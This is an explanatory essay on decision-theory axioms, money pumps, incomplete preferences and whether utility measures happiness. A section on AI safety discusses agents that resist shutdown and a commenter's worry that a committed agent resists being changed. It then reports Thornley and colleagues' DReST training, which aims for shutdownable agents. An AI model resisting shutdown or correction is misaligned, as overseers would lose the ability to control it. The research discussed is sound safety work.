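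Some violations of transitivity contain no cycle of strict preferences. Someone who cares only about taste may be indifferent between coffee with one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, because she can't taste the difference, yet prefer three lumps to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia also discusses a more troubling case from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man wears a device that can cause him pain, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each increase seems worth taking, yet he may reach a setting at which he would give back all the money to return to 0.

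Gustafsson's reply to the coffee case turns the ties into strict preferences. Suppose the roll of a die decides how much sugar she gets:

| | Roll of 1 or 2 | Roll of 3 or 4 | Roll of 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| Gamble 2 | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| Gamble 3 | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

Gamble 1 gives her something better than gamble 2 on a roll of 1 or 2, and something just as good on every other roll. Gamble 2 beats gamble 3 in the same way, and gamble 3 beats gamble 1. If she always prefers a gamble that is never worse and sometimes better, her preferences form a strict cycle, and the dean's method works on her. It is hard to say why she should turn down such a gamble, though she could reject the principle on the grounds that all three gambles give the same chances of one, two and three lumps.

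If only indifference fails to be transitive, numbers can still describe the agent's preferences. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1956 that an agent prefers *x* to *y* when *u*(*x*) exceeds *u*(*y*) by more than some threshold. With scores of 1, 2 and 3 for the three cups and a threshold of 1.5, the coffee drinker notices only the difference between one lump and three. If an agent strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no such scores exist. It has no best option among the three, so its preferences can't guide its choice.

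### Independence

Independence requires an agent to ignore whatever two lotteries have in common. The French economist Maurice Allais published the most famous counterexample in 1953, with prizes in francs. In dollars, it involves four lotteries, each with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
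| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 because they would rather be certain of a million. They also prefer L4 to L3, because they will probably win nothing either way and might as well try for five million. But L1 and L2 differ only on the first 11 tickets, and on those tickets L1 matches L3 and L2 matches L4.

No utility function fits both preferences. Let *u*(0), *u*(1) and *u*(5) be the scores of the three prizes. If the agent prefers L1 to L2, then

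*u*(1) > 0.01*u*(0) + 0.10*u*(5) + 0.89*u*(1)

and subtracting 0.89*u*(1) from both sides gives

0.11*u*(1) > 0.01*u*(0) + 0.10*u*(5)

If it prefers L4 to L3, then

0.90*u*(0) + 0.10*u*(5) > 0.11*u*(1) + 0.89*u*(0)

and subtracting 0.89*u*(0) gives

0.01*u*(0) + 0.10*u*(5) > 0.11*u*(1)

which contradicts the earlier result. Making the agent more averse to risk by changing the scores doesn't help, because the contradiction holds for any scores.

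The philosopher Lara Buchak defends the common pattern in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). Expected utility equals the score of the worst prize plus each possible improvement multiplied by the chance of getting at least that much. Buchak lets the agent replace this chance with a function of it, which describes how much the agent cares about improvements it may not get. Suppose the three prizes score 0, 1 and 2, and a cautious agent squares each chance. L1 is then worth 1, L2 is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, L3 is worth 0.11² = 0.0121, and L4 is worth 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02. The agent prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, as many people do. Without independence, an agent can still have a utility function, but we also need to know its attitude to risk to predict its choices.

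One can also defend the pattern by describing the outcomes more finely. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than just winning nothing, and if so, L2 contains an outcome that L4 does not. Gustafsson accepts this move in some cases. A mother with one treat may not mind which of her two children gets it but still prefer to toss a coin, because getting a treat fairly is a different outcome from getting it unfairly. But if every difference counted, no set of choices could violate an axiom. Gustafsson therefore allows a distinction between outcomes only if it is rational to care about it, so the disagreement is then about whether the regret is reasonable.

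The main argument against choosing as Allais described is again a money pump. Suppose a person who chooses this way holds a ticket that gives her L3 if a fair coin lands heads and L2 if it lands tails. After the toss, a dealer will offer to swap L3 for L4, or L2 for L1, for $2. She prefers the new lottery in both cases, so she will pay. But before the toss, her chances are the same with or without the planned swaps (5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing), so the $2 does not improve them. If she foresees this, she will pay the dealer $1 before the toss to stay away, although she could keep her ticket for free by refusing every offer.

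She might decide in advance to refuse the swap and then stick to her plan, a policy known as resolute choice. Gustafsson objects that once the coin has landed, she prefers the swap, and the plan gives her no reason to act against that preference. He assumes that only the options she can still reach should affect her choice. But someone who cares about the whole spread of possible results may see no reason to disregard half of them once the coin lands. The assumption is close to independence, which also requires her to ignore what happens on the other branches. The money pump shows that she will lose money if she keeps both her preferences and this assumption, but it doesn't show which she should give up.

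### Continuity

Continuity rules out treating one outcome as infinitely worse than another. In an example Gustafsson takes from the economist Armen Alchian, someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but won't accept any chance of death, however small, for the second bar. Continuity requires some chance of death at which she is indifferent between keeping one bar and gambling for two. If the second bar adds 1 to her score and death subtracts a billion, she should accept any chance of death below about one in a billion.

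Almost everyone takes such risks. A person who crosses a busy road to buy the second bar accepts a small chance of death. Refusing all such risks would make ordinary life impossible, and staying at home is also risky.

Gustafsson also offers what he calls almost a money pump. If an agent would not accept any chance of death, however small, for a second candy bar, she will pay a fixed sum, say ten cents, to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of death, and the same sum to remove a chance a million times smaller. The seller collects ten cents each time and gives up almost nothing. But the agent does get a slightly safer lottery for her money, and Gustafsson admits that this is less clearly irrational than paying for nothing and that an infinite difference in preference might justify it. He also notes that some preferences violate continuity alone and never lead to a sure loss. The case for continuity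 is therefore weaker than the case against cycles.

Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences that satisfy the other three axioms without continuity still have expected utilities, but each one is a list of numbers, and the agent compares the lists lexicographically. His theorem doesn't fix the length of the lists. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a condition under which two numbers are enough. The condition is that one outcome is so unsafe that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it, and that continuity holds among the safe lotteries. The agent must then choose the lottery with the highest probability of safety, comparing expected utilities only when those probabilities are equal. A safe outcome scores (0, *u*) and the unsafe one (−1, 0), so a lottery's first expected score is its probability of safety minus 1.

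Shakerinava and colleagues extend the result to agents that act step by step. In one example, an agent has four moves, and leaving certain states carries a 10% chance of disaster. From one starting state, it gives up a high payoff because the route to it is more dangerous. From another, both routes are equally dangerous, so it goes for the payoff. If future payoffs are discounted and there are finitely many states and actions, some fixed policy without randomness is best from every starting state, as is also true for agents with a single payoff at each step. This can fail for a common alternative, maximising one total while keeping another within a limit. The best policy may then depend on where the agent starts and may need to choose at random. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to independence, which their own agents satisfy and the alternative violates.

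In most real situations, however, any two actions differ at least slightly in risk, so the agent would give up any amount of payoff for a negligible gain in safety. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that such objectives suit only cases where no trade-off is acceptable, and that such cases may be uncommon.

### Completeness

Completeness rules out gaps, which are pairs of options where neither is at least as good as the other. A gap is easy to mistake for a tie, because in both cases the agent has no strict preference and will still pick something if it has to choose. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) distinguishes them by slightly improving one option. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer either pot if we add a dollar to it. But an agent with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none if the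 egg comes with a dollar. If it had been indifferent between the egg and the album, transitivity would have required it to prefer the egg with the dollar to the album, so it must have a gap. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang use similar tests to argue that one option can be neither better nor worse than another, nor equally good.

A defender of completeness can reply that the agent just hasn't worked out what it prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia accepts that more thought or information would close some gaps in an agent's preferences, but says that others can't be closed because the options have nothing in common to measure, such as the destruction of the pyramids and the extinction of the giant panda. Gustafsson adds that completeness doesn't require an agent to have already compared everything, just as a calculator can work out any sum without storing the sum of every pair of numbers.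 The small-improvement argument therefore needs gaps that remain after the agent has made the comparison. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, think that gaps are common in ordinary life and that decision theory should give advice to people who have them.

The economist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962. Gustafsson describes Aumann's example of someone comparing a cup of cocoa with a lottery between tea and coffee. She prefers the lottery if tea is likely enough and the cocoa if coffee is likely enough. But there may be no exact probability at which she is indifferent, only a range in which she has no preference either way.

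We can represent her with more than one utility function. Suppose tea scores 1 and coffee 0 on two functions, while cocoa scores 0.4 on one and 0.7 on the other. She prefers one option to another only when it has a higher expected utility on both functions. If the chance of tea is above 70%, the lottery scores higher than cocoa on both, and if it is below 40%, cocoa scores higher on both. Between 40% and 70%, the lottery scores higher on one function and cocoa on the other, so she has a gap. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a general version in 2004. If preferences over lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity, there is a set of utility functions such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when it has at least as high an expected utility on every function in the set. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006)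 gives a related result for agents whose probabilities may also be imprecise.

Aumann's own result uses a single function, which gives a higher expected utility to whatever the agent strictly prefers. For the tea drinker, a function that scores cocoa at 0.55 would work. But it also ranks the cocoa against a lottery with a 60% chance of tea, although she does not. So a higher score for one option doesn't by itself show that she prefers it.

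A set of functions can also produce odd preferences. Suppose outcome P scores 10 on one function and 0 on another, Q scores 0 and 10, and R scores 4 on both. A coin toss between P and Q has an expected score of 5 on both functions, so the agent prefers the toss to R. Yet it prefers neither P nor Q to R, so it knows the toss cannot give it anything it prefers to R. Lederman (2023) shows in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* that this problem is general. When preferences over a rich enough set of options are incomplete, independence conflicts with the principle that a better lottery must have at least one outcome that is better than some outcome of the worse one. Giving up completeness may therefore mean giving up either independence or this principle too.

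### Can an agent with gaps avoid exploitation?

Writers on AI safety have often claimed that "coherence theorems" show that an agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about and not better in any way. Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives the conditions under which preferences have a utility function, but it isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

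A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* objected that this definition is too narrow, and that a coherence theorem is any result that derives some kind of consistency from some way of not harming oneself. Coherence theorems do exist under that looser definition. Thornley's point still matters for completeness, because the results he lists either assume it or don't show what happens to an agent without it.

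Money pumps might supply the missing argument for completeness. Suppose an agent owns the Fabergé egg, and a dealer offers to swap it for the wedding album, then offers to swap them back for a dollar. The agent has no preference at either step, so it might accept both offers and end up with the egg and a dollar less. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) conclude in *Why Not Subagents?* that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy. Wentworth had earlier defended an agent that always keeps whichever pizza it already has, but he changed his mind. Still, the agent's preferences don't force it to accept both offers, and if it accepts only the first, it has the album and has lost no money.

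Gustafsson designs a pump that is harder to avoid. The dealer makes four offers in order, and stops as soon as the agent accepts one:

1. Keep the egg and pay $1.
2. Keep the egg and pay $2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

Suppose the agent is cautious, and never refuses an option if refusing might leave it with something worse and could not leave it with anything it prefers. It might accept or refuse the fourth offer, so refusing the third risks getting the album with a dollar less, and it would accept the third. The second offer is then a choice between the egg with $2 less and the album, and it might take either. So refusing the first offer risks leaving it with the egg and $2 less, and can't lead to anything it prefers to the egg with $1 less. It therefore pays $1 at the first offer, although it could have kept the egg for free by refusing every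 offer.

Thornley's answer is a policy of never choosing an option that the agent strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. An agent with this policy can safely refuse the first offer. It will then refuse the second, because paying $2 is worse than paying $1. If it refuses the album at the third offer, it will also refuse the album with a $1 charge. It ends up with either the egg or the album and pays nothing.

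The policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which options lie ahead. Suppose the agent had turned down A, so the policy ruled out B, which is worse than A, and left only C, which is worse than B. By transitivity, C would also be worse than A. The agent would have known that every option ahead was worse than A, so it would not have turned A down.

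Gustafsson's objection is the one he makes to resolute choice. By the fourth offer, the free swap for the album is no longer available, and he sees no reason for the agent to care that it once was. He thinks accepting the album with the charge isn't irrational. He may be right, but Thornley's policy doesn't require it to be irrational. An agent with no preference between two options can choose by any rule, and a rule based on past offers protects it without any sacrifice. If the agent knows it will follow the rule, it has no reason for the caution that the four-step pump relies on.

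An agent can therefore avoid exploitation without having complete preferences. This also weakens the case for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, continuity and the usual form of independence all assume completeness. His arguments against strict cycles and the Allais pattern don't need that assumption, because the agent in those money pumps strictly prefers each trade it makes, which leaves no preference gaps for Thornley's policy to apply to. An agent that wants to avoid losses therefore still has good reason to avoid strict cycles.

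In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves more generally that an agent avoids sure losses, even under uncertainty, if it chooses from the plans acceptable to it now one that no other such plan strictly dominated earlier. The agent's preferences don't need to be transitive, as long as no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one.

Petersen argues that if an agent knows what choices it may face, repeatedly settling its gaps won't gradually make it behave as if it had none. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule is walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off towards the water. If unforeseen options turn up later, some gaps may close in practice, but he proves a limit on how many. If the agent can rank options within groups but not across them, its choice always remains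 arbitrary among at least one option from each group.

A commenter replied that this just moves the problem to the beginning, because once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as though it had complete preferences that favour the plan, and it may resist anyone who tries to change it. Petersen answers that what was acceptable before the choice shows whether the agent has a gap. Both points seem right. The gap is real, but someone who has to deal with the agent after it has chosen may care more about what it does next.

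### Training an agent to have gaps

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, try to use gaps in an agent's preferences to train AI agents that don't resist being shut down. An agent that prefers longer histories has a reason to prevent shutdown, and one that prefers shorter histories has a reason to cause it. They therefore aim for an agent that has preferences between histories of the same length but none between histories of different lengths. They define preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

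They train simple agents to collect coins in a small grid. In the main example, each run ends after four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin it can reach in a short run is worth 2, and the best in a long run is worth 3. An agent with ordinary payoffs learns to press the button. Their alternative, called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), groups the runs into series of 64 and pays less for a length that the agent has already chosen often in that series. A coin of value *c* earns

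λ^(*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *i* is the number of the current run, *n* is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length, *k* is the number of possible lengths, *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, and λ is 0.9. If the first three runs were all long, the multiplier for the fourth is 0.9^1.5, or about 0.85, if it is also long, and 0.9^−1.5, or about 1.17, if it is short.

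The agent would benefit from alternating between lengths. But it can't tell which run of the series it is in, so the best it can do is choose the length at random, with equal chances, and then collect as much as it can in the time it has. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for this reward does both.

They trained ten agents with each kind of reward, for 131,072 runs per agent. They measured neutrality on a scale from 0, when the agent always chooses the same length, to 1, when it chooses each length half the time. The DReST agents averaged 0.99 and the ordinary agents 0.20. Usefulness, the share of the available coin value that an agent collects for the length it has chosen, was 0.90 for the DReST agents and 0.94 for the others. The DReST agents also learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents, so the randomness did little to reduce their performance.

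We would also expect an agent that is indifferent between two lengths to choose between them at random. In a second experiment, Thornley and colleagues fixed the value of one coin at 1 and varied the other, without adjusting the payoffs to make the two lengths equally rewarding. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10, so the agents chose the less likely length at least about 11% of the time. An indifferent agent would have switched entirely to the better option. The experiment resembles the small-improvement test, but the researchers trained new agents for each value, so no single agent faced both the original choice and the improved one.

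These agents are very simple, and they learned and acted in the same small grids. They could also predict exactly how pressing the button would affect the length of a run, whereas most real actions only change the chances of an earlier or later shutdown. Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses at random between run lengths would not give anything up to shift those chances, just as someone who freely decides by tossing a coin would not then pay to bias the coin. The experiments don't test this claim, but Thornley and colleagues plan to test it in grids where the button works only some of the time.

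## Is the score a measure of happiness?

There is nothing about feelings in the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. A firm or a simple computer program can satisfy them, so it can have a utility function whether or not it feels anything. People still call the scores happiness, partly because economists once meant roughly that by "utility" and partly because most people usually prefer what they expect to make them happier.

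A person can prefer one option while expecting another to make her happier. Suppose a doctor chooses to work in a war zone although she expects to be happier at home. Her utility function has to give the war zone the higher number, because it represents what she prefers. If we call that number happiness, we wrongly imply that she expects to be happier in the war zone. We also make everyone selfish by definition, since whatever a person does for others would count as pursuing her own happiness.

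### From pleasure to choice

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "utility" in 1789 to refer to pleasure and pain. He thought that pleasure and pain determine both what people do and what they ought to do, so he did not need separate words for what people choose and what feels good. Economists kept his meaning through the nineteenth century, as Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) recount in *Back to Bentham?*. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would continuously record the level of a person's pleasure. The amount of happiness between two moments would be the area between the resulting curve and the zero line, with area below the line subtracted. Three hours at level 4 and one hour at level −2, for example, would come to 12 − 2 = 10 units.

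On Edgeworth's scale, zero means feeling neither good nor bad, and one experience can contain twice as much happiness as another. Neither is true of a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale.

The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto argued around 1900 that economists could explain what people buy without measuring pleasure. They only needed to know which combinations of goods a person prefers and which she finds equally good. In 1932 the British economist Lionel Robbins added that no observation can show whether one person gets more satisfaction than another. As a result, according to *The comparability of subjective scales*, economists came to associate utility with preferences and largely gave up on measuring feelings. Their interest began to return in the 1970s.

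The new meaning also changed the claim that people maximise utility. For Bentham, this was a claim about psychology, and someone who knowingly chose misery could refute it. If utility only records choices, choosing misery is no evidence against the claim, and only inconsistent choices can refute it.

### The return of experienced utility

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors gave the two meanings separate names. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, and experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels to live through. They illustrate the difference with a patient who has severe amnesia and owns two toasters, one that works normally and one that gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he has no preference between the toasters. Their decision utilities are therefore equal, even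 though the faulty toaster has a lower experienced utility.

Economists had two standard reasons for ignoring experienced utility: nobody can observe or measure it, and choices reveal it anyway, because a rational person who wants pleasant experiences will choose them. Kahneman and colleagues reply to the first that loudness is as private an experience as pain, yet psychologists have measured it for decades. Reports of how pleasant a sugar solution tastes, or how much a shock hurts, vary with the strength of the stimulus similarly from person to person. Kahneman and colleagues also argue that people can recognise a neutral state, much as they can tell when water feels neither hot nor cold. This would give the scale the natural zero that Edgeworth needed.

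Kahneman and colleagues answer the second point with evidence that people often misjudge their own experiences. People choose partly by their memories of past episodes, which can mislead them, and they are also poor at predicting what they will enjoy. In two experiments, participants could not predict how their liking for ice cream, low-fat yogurt or a piece of music would change over a week of repeated exposure. Most people are also surprised to learn that paraplegics are not always miserable and that lottery winners are not especially happy. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people imagine the moment of becoming paraplegic and use it to judge the years that follow.

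They return to Bentham only in part. They accept that experience is not always the right standard for an outcome, and their analysis applies only where a separate value judgement makes it so. A defender of the choice-based meaning can reply that the patient doesn't know what the toaster will do. If he knew, he would presumably choose the safe one, and his decision utility would match his experience. To find out whether the two kinds of utility differ for reasons other than mistakes, we need to compare what people choose with what they think would make them happier.

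### What people choose and what they think would make them happier

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, made this comparison with 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 Cornell students. They described pairs of options, such as a job that pays $80,000 and allows 7.5 hours of sleep, and one that pays $140,000 but allows only six. Most participants said both which option they thought they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. The others answered only one of the questions, so that the researchers could check whether answering both distorted the results.

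The two answers agreed 83% of the time on average, but the rate varied greatly between situations, as these results from the students show. The percentages exclude students who expected to be equally happy with either option and may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| First option or second option | Would choose the happier option | Happier with the first, would choose the second | Happier with the second, would choose the first |
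|---|---|---|---|
| An apple or an orange | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Visiting family or saving the airfare | 83% | 12% | 5% |
| More sleep or more income | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| A selective college or a more sociable one | 75% | 3% | 22% |
| Following an interest or a practical career | 62% | 35% | 3% |

If carelessness alone caused the disagreements, we would expect them to split about equally between the two directions, as they do for the apple and the orange. In the other rows, most are in the same direction. In all seven situations where one option offered more money, participants favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

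To explain the gaps, Benjamin and colleagues asked the students how each option would affect eleven aspects of life besides their own happiness. Predicted happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in choices within each situation, the other eleven aspects together explained 21%, and all twelve explained 41%. Own happiness was by far the best single predictor, followed by a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status. The other aspects mattered more in decisions that students considered important. For the choice between an interest and a career, happiness alone explained 24% of the variation, and the other aspects added 13 percentage points.

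Only 7% of students said that any mismatch between their answers was an error, although 23% thought they would regret one. Weakness of will doesn't seem to be the main explanation either. Benjamin and colleagues also asked participants what they would *want* themselves to choose, and the other aspects still mattered after the researchers left out everyone whose answer differed from their predicted choice. Asking the same people what they would choose and what would make them happier did exaggerate the gap somewhat. The share who would choose an option differed from the share who expected it to make them happier by 10.8 percentage points on average, compared with 7.4 when different people answered each question.

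The 83% figure depends on which options the researchers offered, because someone may care about things other than happiness and still pick the happier option whenever those things don't outweigh it. Some of the Denver patients chose between leaving a legacy and earning a higher income, at three income levels. Among those whose answers moved consistently towards the income as it grew, 22% gave mismatched answers for at least one level, compared with an average of 12% for any single level.

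These were hypothetical choices and predicted feelings, so the results don't show how people act when the money is real, or how they feel afterwards. But they suggest that people knowingly trade some happiness for other things. One could widen "happiness" to include purpose, status and the welfare of one's family. Participants' choices matched a question about satisfaction with life better than questions about feeling happy. Among the Denver patients, the mismatch was 11% for life satisfaction and 17% for happiness. If "happiness" covers everything a person wants, however, it becomes another name for preference.

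### Averages on a happiness scale

Suppose we do want the score to measure feelings, so we ask people how happy they are. A common American survey question offers three answers: "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". Researchers often number these 1, 2 and 3 and compare averages. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, object that the answers are only ordered, so they don't show that the gap between the first and second is the same size as the gap between the second and third.

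Suppose everyone in town A is pretty happy, while in town B 60% are not too happy and 40% are very happy. If we number the answers 1, 2 and 3 from least to most happy, town A averages 2 and town B 1.8. If we number them 1, 2 and 4 instead, the order of the answers stays the same, but town B now has the higher average, at 2.2. The same problem would arise if a person recorded her moods in two jobs, one steady and one with many bad days and some excellent ones. The order of her ratings would not determine which job had the higher average.

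People who give the same answer may also differ in how happy they are. If a survey offers three answers and we make no further assumptions about the feelings behind them, we can be sure that group A is happier on average than group B only if nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and the share of A giving the highest answer is at least as large as the share of B giving the middle one. In an empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) tested such conditions in nine well-known areas of happiness research and never found them satisfied.

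Researchers usually get around this by assuming that happiness in each group follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Bond and Lang show that this is enough only if the groups have exactly equal variances, meaning that happiness is equally spread out in each. Otherwise we can stretch the scale by replacing each level of happiness *h* with e^(*ch*), where *c* is a positive number. This keeps everyone in the same order but widens the gaps at the top. If a group had mean μ and variance σ² before the stretch, its new mean is

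e^(*c*μ + *c*²σ²/2)

Suppose group A has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and group B has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 1.2. When *c* is 1, both exponents are 1.5 and the groups tie. For any larger *c*, group B is happier on average, because the stretch favours the group with more people at the extremes. When *c* is 2, for instance, the exponents are 4 for A and 4.2 for B. The stretch needed for a tie is not extreme, since it would make happiness less skewed than US income. If the group with the higher mean also has the higher variance, a stretch that widens the gaps at the bottom can reverse the ranking.

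Bond and Lang reversed all nine results in this way. One was the American case of the Easterlin paradox, in which average reported happiness did not rise as the country grew richer. They found that the spread of happiness narrowed as incomes rose. If the differences in happiness among unhappy people are larger than the differences in their scores, this narrowing could mean that average happiness went up.

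All of this assumes that people use the answers in the same way. If men report more happiness than women on a three-answer scale, they may be happier, or they may need less to call themselves very happy. Surveys with four or more answers allow a partial test of this assumption, and the assumption failed every time Bond and Lang tested it.

### How much stretching is plausible?

One reply is to compare medians instead of averages. The median person in town A is pretty happy and the median person in town B is not too happy, and stretching the scale can't change which of them is happier. But the median ignores how happy the happiest 40% of town B are. It also can't replace the average when we use the scores to calculate expected utility.

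Another reply uses the time people take to answer. People tend to decide faster when their feelings are far from the border between two answers, so response times give some information about how people who choose the same answer differ. Liu and Netzer used this in 2023 to relax the assumptions Bond and Lang had criticised.

Kaiser and Vendrik examined when stretching the scale can reverse a result. If we consider only the numbers attached to the answers, a group with more people at or above every cut-off stays ahead however we stretch the scale. In the example, town A has more people who are at least pretty happy, but town B has more who are very happy, so either town can come out ahead, depending on which part of the scale we stretch.

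Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tried to find out how much stretching is realistic. They rated a scale's unevenness from 0, when all steps are equal, to 1, when they are as unequal as possible. In an experiment, they found mild unevenness in how people use happiness scales, and they took their upper estimate of it as the limit of what is plausible. They then reproduced the results of 73 papers on wellbeing published in leading economics journals over fifteen years.

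About 60% of the results changed sign under some stretch, but only about 20% did under a plausible one. These are worst cases, because the researchers searched for whichever stretch would reverse each result, so the 20% figure doesn't mean that a fifth of the findings are wrong. Results with strong statistical support were much more robust. About 94% of those originally significant at the 0.1% level remained significant at the 5% level under any stretch.

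Effect sizes were much less secure. Even with plausible stretches, estimates of how much income would make up for unemployment could vary tenfold. *Measuring the unmeasurable?*, updated in June 2026, likewise reports in its abstract that signs and significance are largely robust but relative magnitudes are not.

This is a good answer to the claim that happiness surveys show almost nothing, though it doesn't refute Bond and Lang's mathematics. Kaiser and Lepinteur assume that any opposing differences among people who give the same answer are too small to outweigh the differences between answers. They offer evidence for this assumption, but without it almost any estimated effect could again have the wrong sign.

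For comparing goals, the result means survey scores can often show which of two conditions goes with more happiness, but not reliably how much more. We could set the sizes of the steps from people's choices between lotteries, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did. But this would measure which gambles people accept, which is decision utility again.

### Happiness as a gap between results and expectations

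In reinforcement learning, it may seem natural to treat the payoffs themselves as the agent's happiness. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, reject this because we can add 100 to every payoff in an endless task without changing which policy is best. The agent would then be much happier although nothing about its problem had changed. They compare payoff to pleasure and define happiness as the difference between how well things turn out and how well the agent expected them to turn out:

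happiness = *r* + γ*V*(after) − *V*(before)

Here *r* is the payoff the agent has just received and γ is the discount factor. *V*(before) is the agent's estimate, before the step, of all the discounted payoffs to come, including *r*. *V*(after) is its estimate, after the step, of the payoffs that remain. Researchers call this quantity the temporal difference error, and many learning programs use it to correct their estimates.

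An agent can therefore be unhappy while receiving a good payoff. In one of their examples, Mary is on a plane and gets a free drink just before she hears that the engines have failed. The drink is slightly better than she expected, but the news makes her estimate of the future much worse. If she had been sure all along that the plane would crash, the announcement would have changed little, and the drink would have made her happy.

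Now suppose an agent receives the same payoff *r* at every step and predicts this correctly. Its estimate of the future is always

*V* = *r* + γ*r* + γ²*r* + … = *r*/(1 − γ)

and its happiness at every step is

*r* + γ*r*/(1 − γ) − *r*/(1 − γ) = *r* − *r* = 0

The size of a constant payoff doesn't affect happiness. If γ is 0.9 and the payoff is 10, the estimate is 100 and happiness is 10 + 90 − 100 = 0. If the payoff is 1,000, happiness is 1,000 + 9,000 − 10,000 = 0. If the payoff of 10 unexpectedly rises to 11 and the agent realises at once that the increase is permanent, its happiness is 11 + 99 − 100 = 10 for that step. Happiness then returns to 0, although the agent is better off from then on.

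Luck in its payoffs can still make an informed agent happy or unhappy. If the agent gets either 20 or nothing at each step, depending on a fair coin flip, its estimate is again 100, and its happiness is 10 after a win and −10 after a loss. Daswani and Leike prove that an agent that knows its world has an expected happiness of zero, whatever its policy. Their result resembles the finding that people often return to their usual level of happiness after good or bad events, but it doesn't explain why some people are usually happier than others.

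Daswani and Leike also tested the definition on data from a smartphone game in which 18,420 people chose between sure rewards and gambles and regularly rated their happiness. The definition's predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the ratings, compared with 0.59 for a model that added up recent payoffs. They consider the test inconclusive because the expected payoff in the game was close to zero, which made payoffs and surprises nearly the same.

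Maximising happiness in this sense differs from maximising payoff because the agent's expectations depend on its plans. If we add up happiness over all steps, discounting it as we discount payoffs, the estimates from neighbouring steps cancel, leaving the total discounted payoff minus the agent's starting estimate. If that estimate were fixed, more happiness would mean more payoff. But an informed agent expects 100 from a plan worth 100 and 10 from a plan worth 10, so its expected total happiness is zero whichever plan it chooses. If it cared only about happiness, it would have no reason to prefer one plan to another.

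Such an agent could make itself happier by underestimating its future payoffs. Suppose its payoffs are always between 0 and 10, γ is 0.9, and it always estimates the value of its future at −50. Its happiness at each step is then *r* − 45 + 50 = *r* + 5, which is positive even when the payoff *r* is 0. But because its estimate is the same in every situation, it has no basis for planning ahead.

However, low expectations don't always increase happiness. In another example from Daswani and Leike, an agent can stay where it is and receive nothing, or lose 1 by moving to a place that gives a reward of 2 at every step. A pessimist that expects the move to turn out badly never tries it, and its happiness stays at zero. An optimist that expects a small gain moves and is unhappy for one step, but then it is happy until its estimates match its rewards.

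## Must an agent carry the scores inside it?

Many learning programs store estimates of their future payoffs and consult them before acting, but a runner who picks her pace sensibly may store nothing of the kind. If her preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, some set of scores fits her choices. We would need other evidence to conclude that she computes those scores in order to choose.

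### Description and mechanism

Economists usually claim only that a utility function describes an agent's choices. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) retell the economist Milton Friedman's 1953 comparison to an expert billiards player, who shoots as if he had a sophisticated grasp of geometry, although he may have none. In the same way, people may choose as if they computed and compared values.

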